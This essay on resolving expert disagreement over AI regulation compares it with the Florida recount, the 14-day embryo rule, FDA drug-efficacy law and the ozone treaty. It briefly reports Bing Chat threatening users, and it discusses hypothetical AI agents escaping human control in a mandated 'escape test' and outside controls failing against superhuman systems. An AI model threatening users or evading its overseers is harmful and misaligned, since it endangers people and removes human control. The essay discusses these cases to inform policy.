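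Observers sometimes disagree about how a dispute ended. In a survey of research on controversies, Martin gives the example of Linus Pauling's claim that huge doses of vitamin C can control cancer. Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, reported in 1979 and 1985, found that they did not. On one account, the trials refuted Pauling and only stubbornness kept the argument going. On another, the Mayo researchers ignored Pauling's theory of how the treatment worked, and the medical establishment ended the dispute by denying him a platform and blocking further trials. Pauling never gave in, which is consistent with both accounts. Anyone judging whether an AI evaluation has resolved a question should therefore ask the people who lost as well as counting those who agree.

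### Why a court could end the Florida dispute

The best-known argument for settling technical disputes by procedure is about counting votes. Sarewitz (2004) uses it in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* to introduce the larger claim that more science can deepen a political dispute.

The American presidential election of 2000 depended on Florida, where the first full count separated George W. Bush and Al Gore by about 1,800 votes out of almost six million. The count excluded more than 175,000 ballots because they appeared to show votes for more than one candidate or for none. The state certified Bush as the winner by 537 votes, less than one three-hundredth of the number of uncounted ballots. Thirty-six days after the election, the US Supreme Court stopped further recounts and let the certified result stand.

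Sarewitz asks what would have happened if both candidates had handed the vote count to a team of disinterested experts. Statisticians would have needed to model the error rates of different voting machines. Psychologists would have studied whether a confusing ballot led people to vote for the wrong candidate, and engineers would have tested why some voters failed to punch a clean hole in the card. Other experts would have reviewed this work and found fault with it, even though the question seems ideal for experts because its answer is a whole number found by addition.

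Then somebody would have had to decide what counted as a valid vote. If a voter punched a hole for Gore and also wrote in his name, the machine registered two votes, although the voter plainly meant one. Whether to count voters' intentions or only correctly marked ballots is not a technical question, and the answer favoured one side because many of the uncounted ballots came from Democratic areas. The *Miami Herald* later sponsored an unofficial recount of these ballots and found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria.

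The court was faster because it only had to decide which count would stand and when the counting would stop, without finding out who had more votes. The dispute reached closure in McMullin's sense when Gore conceded the next day while saying that he strongly disagreed with the ruling.

Sarewitz gives two conditions for its success. Most people already accepted the rules under which courts and officials decide elections, so those who disliked the result still accepted it. The result was also temporary, since voters could revisit it four years later. Sarewitz is somewhat generous to the court, which split five to four and many Democrats thought partisan, though the losing side did let the winner govern. The panel of experts in the comparison is also imagined, and a real one with a deadline and a fixed definition of a vote might have done better than Sarewitz supposes.

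A licensing law for AI would work in a similar way. The regulator in the Larch example has to decide whether more than two of the 200 copies escaped within 48 hours, not whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent or 20. Because the law specifies in advance whose count is official, an optimist and a pessimist could both obey the result.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Bush's opponents could try again in 2004, but a decision about AI could not be reversed if it led to human extinction. Less extreme decisions can also be permanent, since a company cannot recall a model once strangers have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. A person who thinks the losing side may not survive has much less reason to accept the verdict than Gore had.

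Repetition makes this worse. Suppose a regulator approves 50 models, and each approval independently carries a 1 percent chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. Making a serious mistake once in 100 decisions is a reasonably good record for election officials, because the damage ends with the term of office, but it is a bad record for an AI regulator whose mistakes can't be reversed.

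Optimists can reply that refusing a model also does permanent harm. If AI could cure a disease, patients would die during a two-year delay. That is true, but the decision itself is easier to reverse, because a regulator who wrongly refuses a model in March can approve it in June. It would make sense to require stronger evidence before an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, than before a limited trial the company can stop. This does put the burden of proof on one side, as optimists may object, but any procedure has to put it somewhere.

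Florida's other condition, established institutions with clear authority, is also harder to meet in AI regulation. American courts and election officials had 53 earlier presidential elections behind them, whereas most AI regulators are no more than a few years old. A state also had clear authority over its own vote count, but a model that one country forbids may be for sale in another. Procedure therefore looks better suited to deciding which models may go on sale this year than to deciding whether anyone should build a system that might escape human control.

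### The 14-day rule

The long-standing limit on research with human embryos is a closer parallel to AI, because the people who disagreed about it thought lives were at stake. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, was born in England in 1978. Four years later, the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on what the law should allow.

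The committee's 16 members never agreed on the moral status of an embryo. When they reported in 1984, three of them opposed all research on embryos and four others opposed creating embryos for research. The majority recommended allowing research on an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making any later research a crime.

The number had a biological basis. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks out the future body, appears at about 15 days. Until around then an embryo can split into twins, so some people argue that no individual yet exists. However, the Warnock committee conceded in its report that development is continuous and that no single stage is decisive. The committee wanted a precise limit mainly because the public needed one, and Warnock later defended counting in days by saying that everybody can count to 14.

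Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In April 1990, after a long campaign by scientists and patients, the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to permit it. Some members had changed their minds and an election had replaced others, but more than a third of those voting were still opposed. The resulting law, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, set up a licensing authority and made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond the limit, with a maximum sentence of ten years. At least a dozen countries wrote the same limit into law, and scientific bodies elsewhere put it in their guidelines.

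Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research held for decades while people continued to disagree about whether embryos deserve protection. The Catholic Church still taught that they do from conception, while many scientists thought of an early embryo as a cluster of cells with no claim to protection. Neither had to adopt the other's view, because a laboratory could comply by getting a licence and not keeping any embryo past 14 days.

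The rule was also easy to follow, because for most of that time nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. Its first real test came in 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the rule. No federal law required the New York team to stop, which suggests that the limit influenced researchers even without legal force.

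The same experiments reopened the argument, because scientists could now learn something by growing embryos past 14 days, perhaps about why so many pregnancies fail early. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research took this work off its list of forbidden experiments and recommended public discussion and case-by-case review. Britain's licensing authority backed a limit of 28 days in November 2024, although only Parliament can change the law.

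For 30 years, people could support the 14-day limit on embryo research for different reasons without discovering that they disagreed. Now they had to state those reasons. Someone who accepted 14 days because they believed an individual begins at about that point has no reason to accept 28, but someone who cared about the capacity to feel pain may well accept it, because a 28-day embryo has no working brain.

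### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of arrangement an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a particular rule or outcome without agreeing on the general theory that would justify it. In one of his examples, some people support protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because they value stable ecosystems, and others because a rare plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein also recognised the opposite pattern, in which people share an abstract principle such as free speech but disagree about what it requires in a given case.

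These two patterns differ greatly in how useful they are to a regulator. Almost everyone in the AI dispute can endorse the principle that AI should be safe, but that doesn't help a regulator decide whether Larch may release its model. A regulator can base the decision on an agreement that three escapes mean failure, even if nobody agrees why the number should be three.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such agreements for AI policy. They thought researchers worried about the near-term effects of AI and those worried about its long-term dangers could cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own outlooks. They considered the method most suitable when action is urgent and agreement on the underlying questions does not seem close.

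Stix and Maas called such an agreement a stopgap and warned that it might suddenly break down when new questions arose. They also warned that careless wording may hide the lack of an agreed policy and merely add to the AI principles that have little effect. They admitted that their proposal takes a side, because a person who thinks AI is not urgent has no reason to accept a stopgap. An optimist who expects decades of gradual change, for example, can reasonably ask why the theory has to be left incomplete.

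### Attempts at common ground on AI

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, applied a similar idea to American politics. They described a feud between "doomers", who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and "ethicists", who object to harms it already causes, such as surveillance and bad working conditions for the people who label its data. Arnold and Toner thought both groups should want more expertise in government, better methods of measuring AI systems, independent audits, a public register of incidents, disclosure by companies, and clear liability for harm. A doomer might want the register because small failures reveal how a future system could fail badly, while an ethicist might want it because the people harmed deserve redress.

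Their more specific proposals included requiring federal agencies to buy certain AI systems only if an independent auditor has certified them, and having a public body oversee those auditors, as one already does for auditors of company accounts. But the two camps already agreed that governments should regulate AI. Their plan was partly meant to defeat the technology companies and investors who disagreed, so it is better evidence that critics of the industry can form a coalition than that optimists and pessimists can settle their differences.

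*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, comes closer to agreement. It brought together Narayanan and Kapoor with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027* and expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why they found a middle ground so hard to reach. But at a two-day workshop in July, several of the five had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote a first draft of the statement, and the others revised it until they thought it represented their views.

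The group agreed on 11 points. They all thought that alignment was unsolved, that AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that a rapid improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret. They also wanted the law to require developers to be open about their safety measures, with independent auditors testing models during and after training. Nobody had to compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor could support disclosure because it is useful in any future, and the *AI 2027* group could support it because they feared a sudden acceleration inside a company.

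The two opposed groups' shared forecasts have held up less well than their shared policies. Both groups expected that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. As Live Science reported in September 2026, OpenAI's agents have since solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, so the forecast has already failed if mathematics counts as science. Opposed groups can make the same mistake, and a rule that relies on their shared forecast will then be wrong too. The case for auditing and disclosure depended much less on when AI would gain this ability.

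The statement also contains a disagreement that has not yet mattered in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can manage AI largely through controls outside the model, such as limits on what it may do. Kokotajlo and colleagues agree about weaker systems, but expect such controls to fail once AI far exceeds human ability. Both groups support outside controls today. If a company asked to release a far more capable model because its controls were good, they would probably give different answers, as supporters of the 14-day rule did when somebody proposed extending it to 28 days.

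*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) aims for resolution more than closure. NeurIPS is the largest AI research conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Bommasani argues that AI policy has ways to produce evidence and to summarise it, notably the International AI Safety Report led by Bengio, but no established way for scientists to form a consensus. Bommasani proposes a standing working group, a special track for papers, and public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

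The model for settling such disputes is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists reach conclusions through repeated discussion instead of voting. When they can't agree, they report the uncertainty in standard terms with defined numerical probabilities. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto a change that misstates the science.

Bommasani deliberately sets aside whether governments should regulate AI and asks narrower questions. For instance, the EU's AI Act requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on what the state of the art is. If they did, regulators would know what the law requires, even if researchers still disagreed about the risk of extinction.

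Bommasani acknowledges that the IPCC's record also contains a warning for AI. Scientists agree most easily on expected outcomes they can quantify, so seeking consensus may play down extreme possibilities, which are what AI experts disagree about most. The conference also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, and a pessimist could use this to dismiss a reassuring conclusion.

Scientific societies have tried this before with poor results. According to *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy*, the Genetics Society of America spent three years on a resolution about genetics, race and intelligence, which it published in 1976 in the hope of settling a bitter public dispute. Its members disagreed so much that the resolution, which was meant for the public, became a report on their own disagreement and had little effect. NeurIPS could have the same trouble if it took on the large questions.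 If it held a vote instead, it might face the complaint that critics made about the astronomers' vote, that only a few hundred of the union's 9,000 members were still in the room.

### When the conflict comes back

Critics can object that all these arrangements postpone a conflict without removing it. Suppose optimists and pessimists both support a law that keeps AI out of "critical systems", and a hospital then wants an AI agent to manage its intensive care beds. The optimists expect the agent to save lives, but the pessimists think it is exactly what the law was meant to prevent. Someone now has to decide what "critical" means, and the only guide is the reasons that the drafters left out of the law to avoid a dispute. By then, each side may also feel that the other has cheated.

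This objection is strongest against vague agreements. The 14-day rule lasted so long partly because people could apply it without a theory of the embryo, and a pass mark of two escapes would be similarly easy to apply. A precise rule can be arbitrary, as Warnock's committee largely admitted its own was, but people who disagree about everything else can still tell whether someone has broken it. Precision does not help once people want to change the rule, although by then they may be arguing about one number instead of the whole subject.

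Postponing a conflict can also be very valuable. Between 1990 and 2016, British scientists did embryo research that a ban would have stopped, and opponents had a legally enforced limit on that research. Neither side would have been better off waiting for the other to give in.

A rule on AI is unlikely to last anything like 26 years. The embryo limit was far beyond what laboratories could do when Parliament adopted it, whereas METR's measure of AI's abilities more than doubled during a single LEAP survey. An agreement would therefore need frequent reviews, and the parties would have to settle in advance who conducts them and which rule applies in the meantime. Otherwise, the side that benefits from the existing rule could keep it by refusing to discuss a new one.

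## The argument that binding rules produce evidence experts can share

People can agree on a rule for different reasons without changing their beliefs. A more ambitious argument is that a binding rule can change those beliefs by bringing out evidence that nobody would otherwise see. Such a rule is information-forcing, meaning it makes people disclose evidence they have or produce evidence they could gather.

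The argument depends on four claims. The first is that the dispute over AI is partly about facts. The second is that companies hold the evidence that would settle those factual questions, or could produce it but have no reason to. The third is that a binding rule can make companies produce and disclose this evidence. The fourth is that experts on both sides will accept the evidence once they have seen it and revise their estimates.

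The claim about facts is true, but it covers less of the dispute than the argument's supporters might hope, because even the best crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration would have closed only about 5 percent of the gap.

The claim that companies keep the evidence to themselves has better support. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on the decisions behind them, although other researchers could have learned from one. A company may also prefer not to find out about faults in its products. The paper cites a legal guide that warns businesses about engineers who describe a design fault in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later use it to sway a jury.

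A rule that only made companies disclose what they know could therefore backfire, since the easiest way to comply would be to know less. To work, the rule has to penalize companies for not knowing, for instance by keeping a product off the market until somebody has tested it.

### What shared evidence does to two estimates

Even when experts accept a result and revise their estimates correctly, those estimates may not get closer together. Suppose a law requires Larch, the imaginary AI company, and its competitors to run the escape test. Two experts disagree about how likely it is that agents of the current kind, once in wide use, will evade human control on a large scale. The pessimist puts the chance at 20 percent and the optimist at 0.1 percent. They agree that a model has an 80 percent chance of failing the test if the danger is real and a 10 percent chance if it is not. A failure is therefore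 eight times as likely if the danger is real, a figure called the likelihood ratio.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The pessimist's 20 percent equals odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 2, or a probability of about 67 percent. The optimist's odds rise from about 0.001 to 0.008, which is still only 0.8 percent. The table shows what happens if more models fail independently of one another.

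| Failed tests | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.8% | 65.9 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 6.0% | 88.1 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.3 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 19.5 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 97.0% | 2.9 |

The gap between the two experts more than triples after one failure and keeps growing after the second. Anyone who surveyed them at that point would conclude that the law had entrenched their disagreement, even though both had responded correctly to the evidence. By the fifth failure, they agree for almost any practical purpose.

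Each failure raises both experts' log-odds by the same amount, the natural logarithm of 8 (about 2.08), so the distance between them stays at 5.52. Their probabilities converge only because neither can go above 100 percent, which leaves the pessimist's estimate less room to rise than the optimist's.

Reassuring results narrow the percentage-point gap much faster. A model has a 20 percent chance of passing if the danger is real and a 90 percent chance if it is not, so a pass multiplies the odds of danger by 2/9. After one pass, the pessimist's estimate falls to 5.3 percent and the optimist's to 0.02 percent.

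This result depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose both experts allow a 1 percent chance that the test is defective and fails every model, dangerous or not. Five failures on the same test then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 33, compared with 32,768 for five independent failures. The pessimist ends at 89 percent and the optimist at only 3 percent, because the optimist now finds a broken test the most plausible explanation. A law that requires different kinds of test, run by different people, would therefore reduce disagreement more than one that requires the same test repeatedly. This assumes that the experts agree on what a failure means, which they often don't.

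### Proof that a drug works

The longest-running test of an information-forcing rule comes from American medicine. In the 1930s a manufacturer sold Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail, as a cure for diabetes. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the manufacturer to court, the manufacturer produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by the agency's historian Junod, recounts that the FDA still lost because the law then required proof that the manufacturer had meant to defraud.

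In 1938, after an untested medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but not that they worked. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief lawyer, recalled that a company would hand samples to a doctor and get back a letter saying, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

Researchers already had a better method, the controlled trial, which compares patients who receive a drug with similar patients who do not. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill tested streptomycin against tuberculosis this way in the 1940s, when Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone. Hill's team assigned patients to treatment at random, which stopped doctors from choosing the healthier ones. Many researchers were slow to adopt the method, and one expert estimated in 1951 that 45 percent of clinical trials had no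 control group.

In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry's high prices, and the companies justified them by citing the cost of their research. That drew attention to how poor much of the research was. Then thalidomide, a sedative on sale in more than 40 countries, turned out to cause severe birth defects, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962.

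Companies now had to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug did what they claimed. In American law this is a fairly low standard, less than a preponderance of the evidence, but the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations by qualified experts. Those words were added to the bill in a late compromise, and by one account the industry did not fully understand what it had agreed to. Congress left experts to work out what the words meant. The amendments also required companies to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug, whereas under the 1938 law they could start if the agency had not responded within 60 days.

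### The Drug Efficacy Study

Congress applied the new standard to old drugs too. About 4,000 drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety since 1938 were still on sale, and in 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. Thirty panels of six experts examined the manufacturers' best evidence, the published literature and the FDA's files, and drew on their own experience. They rated every claimed use on a scale from "effective" to "ineffective", with a separate category for combinations whose ingredients added nothing to each other.

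The results embarrassed the industry and the doctors who had relied on it. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the panels had evaluated about 16,500 claims and found 70 percent of them without substantial support. Only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* gives a lower figure, with 40 percent of uses rated less than "effective", but likewise reports that only about one drug in eight passed on every claim. After reviewing further data and designing new trials where necessary, the agency concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work. More than 1,000 drugs and combinations left the market.

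In many cases, the study found a lack of evidence. Companies had sold some of these drugs for over 20 years without running a trial that could show whether they worked, and had no reason to run one until a rule threatened to take the drugs off the market.

### Panalba

In other cases the evidence existed, but the company kept it to itself. The Upjohn Company had sold Panalba, a fixed combination of the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin, since 1957. All 30 members of the five panels that reviewed such combinations wanted them off the market, because no combination worked better than its ingredients did separately. The FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, expected about one in five Panalba patients to have an allergic or similar reaction to the novobiocin.

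FDA regulations had required Upjohn to submit its studies in 1964 and again in 1966. According to *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969), the company still did not hand over a series of controlled studies from 1960 and earlier, and they came to light only when an inspector with legal authority searched its files in March 1969. In one double-blind study of 50 pneumonia patients, Panalba did no better than tetracycline alone. Other studies found that a dose of Panalba left less of each of its antibiotics in the blood than a dose of that antibiotic by itself. Upjohn said it had not submitted the studies because they supported no valid conclusions.

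Upjohn fought the withdrawal in court. It submitted 54 documents, many of them testimonials, and pointed out that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed Panalba and that patients had taken 750 million doses. In *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit quoted Hill's remark that in medicine "there is no magical safety in numbers" and held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not, on their own, substantial evidence.

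The FDA had meanwhile defined a well-controlled study. Researchers had to have a plan, choose suitable patients, guard against bias, and compare the drug with a placebo, another treatment, no treatment or historical records. A company that could not offer such evidence would lose its drug's approval without a hearing. A federal court in Delaware threw out the first version of these rules because the agency had not let the industry comment on them, as the same court recalled in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970). The FDA issued them again in May 1970, and the courts upheld them. By the end of 1971, the agency had turned down dozens of requests for hearings and had not found any manufacturer's evidence sufficient to justify one.

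The Supreme Court approved this approach in 1973, explaining that Congress had considered physicians' impressions and beliefs "treacherous", however fervently held. But most of the justices also thought that Hynson, the company in the case, had submitted enough to deserve a hearing, so the FDA could not simply dismiss whatever it received.

Settling thousands of cases this way has taken decades. According to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the agency published one final decision in May 2026, on hormone tablets whose docket number dates from the 1970s. A few proceedings remain open, and companies may keep selling the drugs involved until those proceedings end.

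### Whose minds changed

The Panalba case is weak evidence that rules narrow disagreement among experts, since the leading specialists already agreed. They had denounced fixed combinations of antibiotics since the first ones went on sale. The American Medical Association's drug council had called the products irrational for at least a dozen years, though the association's journal kept printing advertisements for them. The specialists disagreed with Upjohn and thousands of ordinary prescribers, and the rule ended that dispute by removing the drug. Nobody appears to have asked the prescribers what they believed before and after the removal.

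Opinion about method is a better example of narrowing disagreement. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, recalled that most older studies were "inadequate beyond belief", often with no written protocol and almost never with a statistical plan. He said everyone later came to believe that a trial should have a real hypothesis, an outcome chosen in advance and an analysis plan. Researchers founded an international Society for Clinical Trials in 1978, and other countries took up the American model.

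Temple worked for the FDA and was describing its success, and a company that wants approval will run controlled trials whatever its scientists privately think. Controlled trials had also been gaining ground since Hill's trial, and in the early 1960s researchers at other government agencies already knew more about good trials than the FDA did. The 1962 amendments probably made everyone else use a standard that the best researchers already accepted. Regulators of AI have no equally well-established test to adopt.

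Drug trials also measure something close to what is in dispute. To find out whether Panalba cures pneumonia better than tetracycline, researchers can give each drug to patients with pneumonia and count the recoveries. They cannot run a similar trial to find out whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A failed escape test supports one step in the argument that it will, so an optimist can accept the result and still reject the next step.

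### The argument over delay

Experts came to agree on how to test drugs but still disagreed about whether the law was a good idea. Critics say it kills people by keeping useful drugs from them. The economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the amendments in 1973 and concluded that they had done patients more harm than good. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), from a website critical of the agency, makes the same case with three comparisons: drug approvals before and after 1962, the availability and safety of drugs in America and abroad, and the use of drugs for approved and unapproved purposes.

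Far fewer new drugs reached the American market each year after 1962. Judging by the older drugs, some of the missing ones would have been useless, so their absence was no loss. But nobody can examine a drug that a company never developed. The amendments produced a great deal of evidence about drugs but very little about their own effects, because Congress applied the new rule to the whole industry and left no comparison group.

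Critics were still making this argument in 2020, although the FDA's anniversary history describes the debate as fading after 1992, when companies began paying fees towards faster reviews. Pressure over delay also changed the rules. During the AIDS epidemic, desperate patients demanded drugs that researchers had not finished testing. The agency refused to open its trials to anyone who wanted to join, arguing that such trials were less likely to provide answers. But it created other ways to get unproven drugs, and from 1992 it could explicitly approve some on indirect signs of benefit, such as a change in a blood count, usually with further study to follow. Patients, doctors and officials could all accept controlled trials and still disagree about how long a dying person should wait for the results.

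An AI law that required tests before release would probably leave experts with a similar disagreement. Each test would teach them more about a model, but they would still have to guess how much benefit people lost during the delay, and optimists would guess higher than pessimists.

### A model of compulsory testing

Congress wrote the drug laws in response to disasters. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) derives a similar arrangement for AI mathematically, from the assumption that developers and the rest of society disagree about the harm AI will do.

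Their model has a single developer, N households and two periods. In simplified notation, each sale gives the buyer a benefit b and does an expected harm h to everyone, including the developer, for instance by making fraud easier or polarising politics. The developer can charge b and bears only its own share of the harm, so it releases the system to everyone if h ≤ b. A planner who counts the harm to everybody would do so only if

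h ≤ b/(N + 1)

With 100 households and a benefit of 10, the developer will tolerate an expected harm of up to 10 per person, but the planner will tolerate only about 0.1.

Economists usually deal with such a gap by taxing the developer for the damage it does to others. This works if everyone has the same beliefs. But suppose society expects each sale to do a harm of 1 per person, or 101 in total, while the more optimistic developer expects 0.05 per person. The developer expects each sale to cost it about 5 in tax and its own losses, and it earns 10, so it goes ahead. It will learn of its mistake from the tax bill only after people have suffered, and it can't pay more in damages than it owns.

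The regulator could instead charge developers in advance for expected harm and add a surcharge for those who are optimistic. But to set the surcharge, it would have to know what each developer really believes, and a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be worried.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that a direct rule avoids this problem. When uncertainty is high, the regulator limits the system to a small group of users, observes the results, and then either approves a general release or orders a withdrawal. It never needs to find out what the developer thinks. The best number of users for the trial is

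m = κ × min{[αΛN/κ]^(1/(1 − α)), 1}

where κ is the number of users that guarantees an informative result, α (between 0 and 1) determines how much a smaller trial reveals, and Λ is the expected value of the information divided by the expected cost of exposing one more person. Take N = 100, κ = 20 and α = 0.5. If the planner's Λ is 0.2, the trial should have 5 users. An optimistic developer, who expects less harm from the trial and more profit afterwards, might have a Λ of 0.4 and would choose 20. In this model, then, the developer is willing to experiment, but on too many people.

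Regulators already use versions of this policy. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since done something similar.

The model is theoretical, and it supports the idea that binding rules can settle a dispute more than the idea that they narrow expert disagreement. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers and society hold their different beliefs "dogmatically". Both learn from the trial, but they need not end up agreeing, and the regulator acts on society's estimate. The model gives society only one estimate, but in the real dispute society includes both LeCun and Bengio, and somebody has to decide whose estimate the regulator will use.

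The model also assumes that withdrawing a system stops the harm. That is reasonable for a financial product, but not for an agent that escapes during its trial. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge other problems, including companies that gain influence over their regulator, harms that are hard to measure, and compliance costs that could stifle innovation.

### Whether to wait for the evidence

Some AI researchers think governments should hold back because so little has been established about AI's risks. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Narayanan and 15 others, 2024) argues that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies to address it. The paper also sets four goals: a classification of the ways AI could do harm, research on how much risk AI adds in each case beyond that of existing technology, a classification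 of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

Politicians were making similar arguments. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced models that year, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence such models could cause mass casualties.

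Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get. The evidence researchers already have about AI is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and they employ or fund many of the people who study them. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily catch a chatbot insulting an ethnic group, but the same tests often miss subtler biases. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings.

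Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades insisting that the science was too uncertain to justify action. They point out that *A Path* had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. Readers should have been told about these ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single camp.

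Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a rule on nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because such rules can reduce the uncertainty.

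Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that a government could adopt without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, submit to independent assessment, monitor what happens after release, and report serious incidents. The law would also protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would make careless paperwork risky. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared fully required independent risk assessments. The EU came closest to having all 15 rules.

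Developers might object that these rules are burdensome. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this, and that the worst result of a registration rule would be some unnecessary paperwork. That is a fair answer for registration but not enough for the whole list, since independent assessments and continuous monitoring cost money, and small companies have made no such promises. Another objection is that the information will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, it will be because the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

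A more serious weakness in the argument that rules will narrow disagreement is that it barely addresses whether skeptics will believe the evidence. Upjohn dismissed its own controlled studies. Process rules would give optimists and pessimists more shared facts, but the example of the two experts suggests that a few alarming facts could push their estimates further apart before bringing them together.

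The two groups of researchers were always closer than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussing their paper with them. In 2025 Bommasani and 19 co-authors published a new statement in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, in which they also considered how policy could speed up the production of evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) prepared *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for a working group advising Newsom, and in it they favoured more transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting.

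The two groups could still disagree about a law like the 1962 amendments, which required evidence and banned sales until the evidence arrived. A rule that Larch must run the escape test and publish the result is process regulation, and both groups could support it on what researchers know today. A rule that Larch may not release the model until it passes is substantive regulation as well. It gives Larch a much stronger reason to produce the evidence, but *A Path* calls for strong evidence before commitments of that kind.

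## How the ozone treaty changed what industry told the experts

American drug law made companies produce evidence by keeping their products off the market until they did. A rule can also give companies a reason to share what they already know. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that limited chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer, did not require companies to reveal what they knew about substitutes. Yet within two years, engineers from companies that used the chemicals were telling governments how to do without them.

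### A dispute about science and a dispute about feasibility

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a safe coolant for refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and plastic foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases drift up to the stratosphere intact. Sunlight breaks them apart there and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, so the hypothesis meant that ordinary products might endanger health.

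People argued about whether CFCs were destroying ozone, which was a question for atmospheric scientists. They also argued about how far and how soon industry could cut its use of CFCs, and at what cost, which was mostly a question for engineers.

The scientific case became weaker before it became stronger. Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the science grew less certain in the early 1980s as researchers discovered how complicated the chemistry was. A 1981 chemical industry assessment, which the UN Environment Programme keeps online, cited three analyses of ozone measurements from the 1970s that all found slight increases, none distinguishable from zero. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 9 percent, according to a New Jersey Institute of Technology timeline, and opponents of regulation in Congress seized on the report.

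In 1985, British scientists in Antarctica reported that springtime ozone above their station was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. Richard Benedick, who had been the treaty's chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the British government opposed controls on CFCs and stopped paying for the mission. He said American chemical companies paid instead because they wanted an answer either way.

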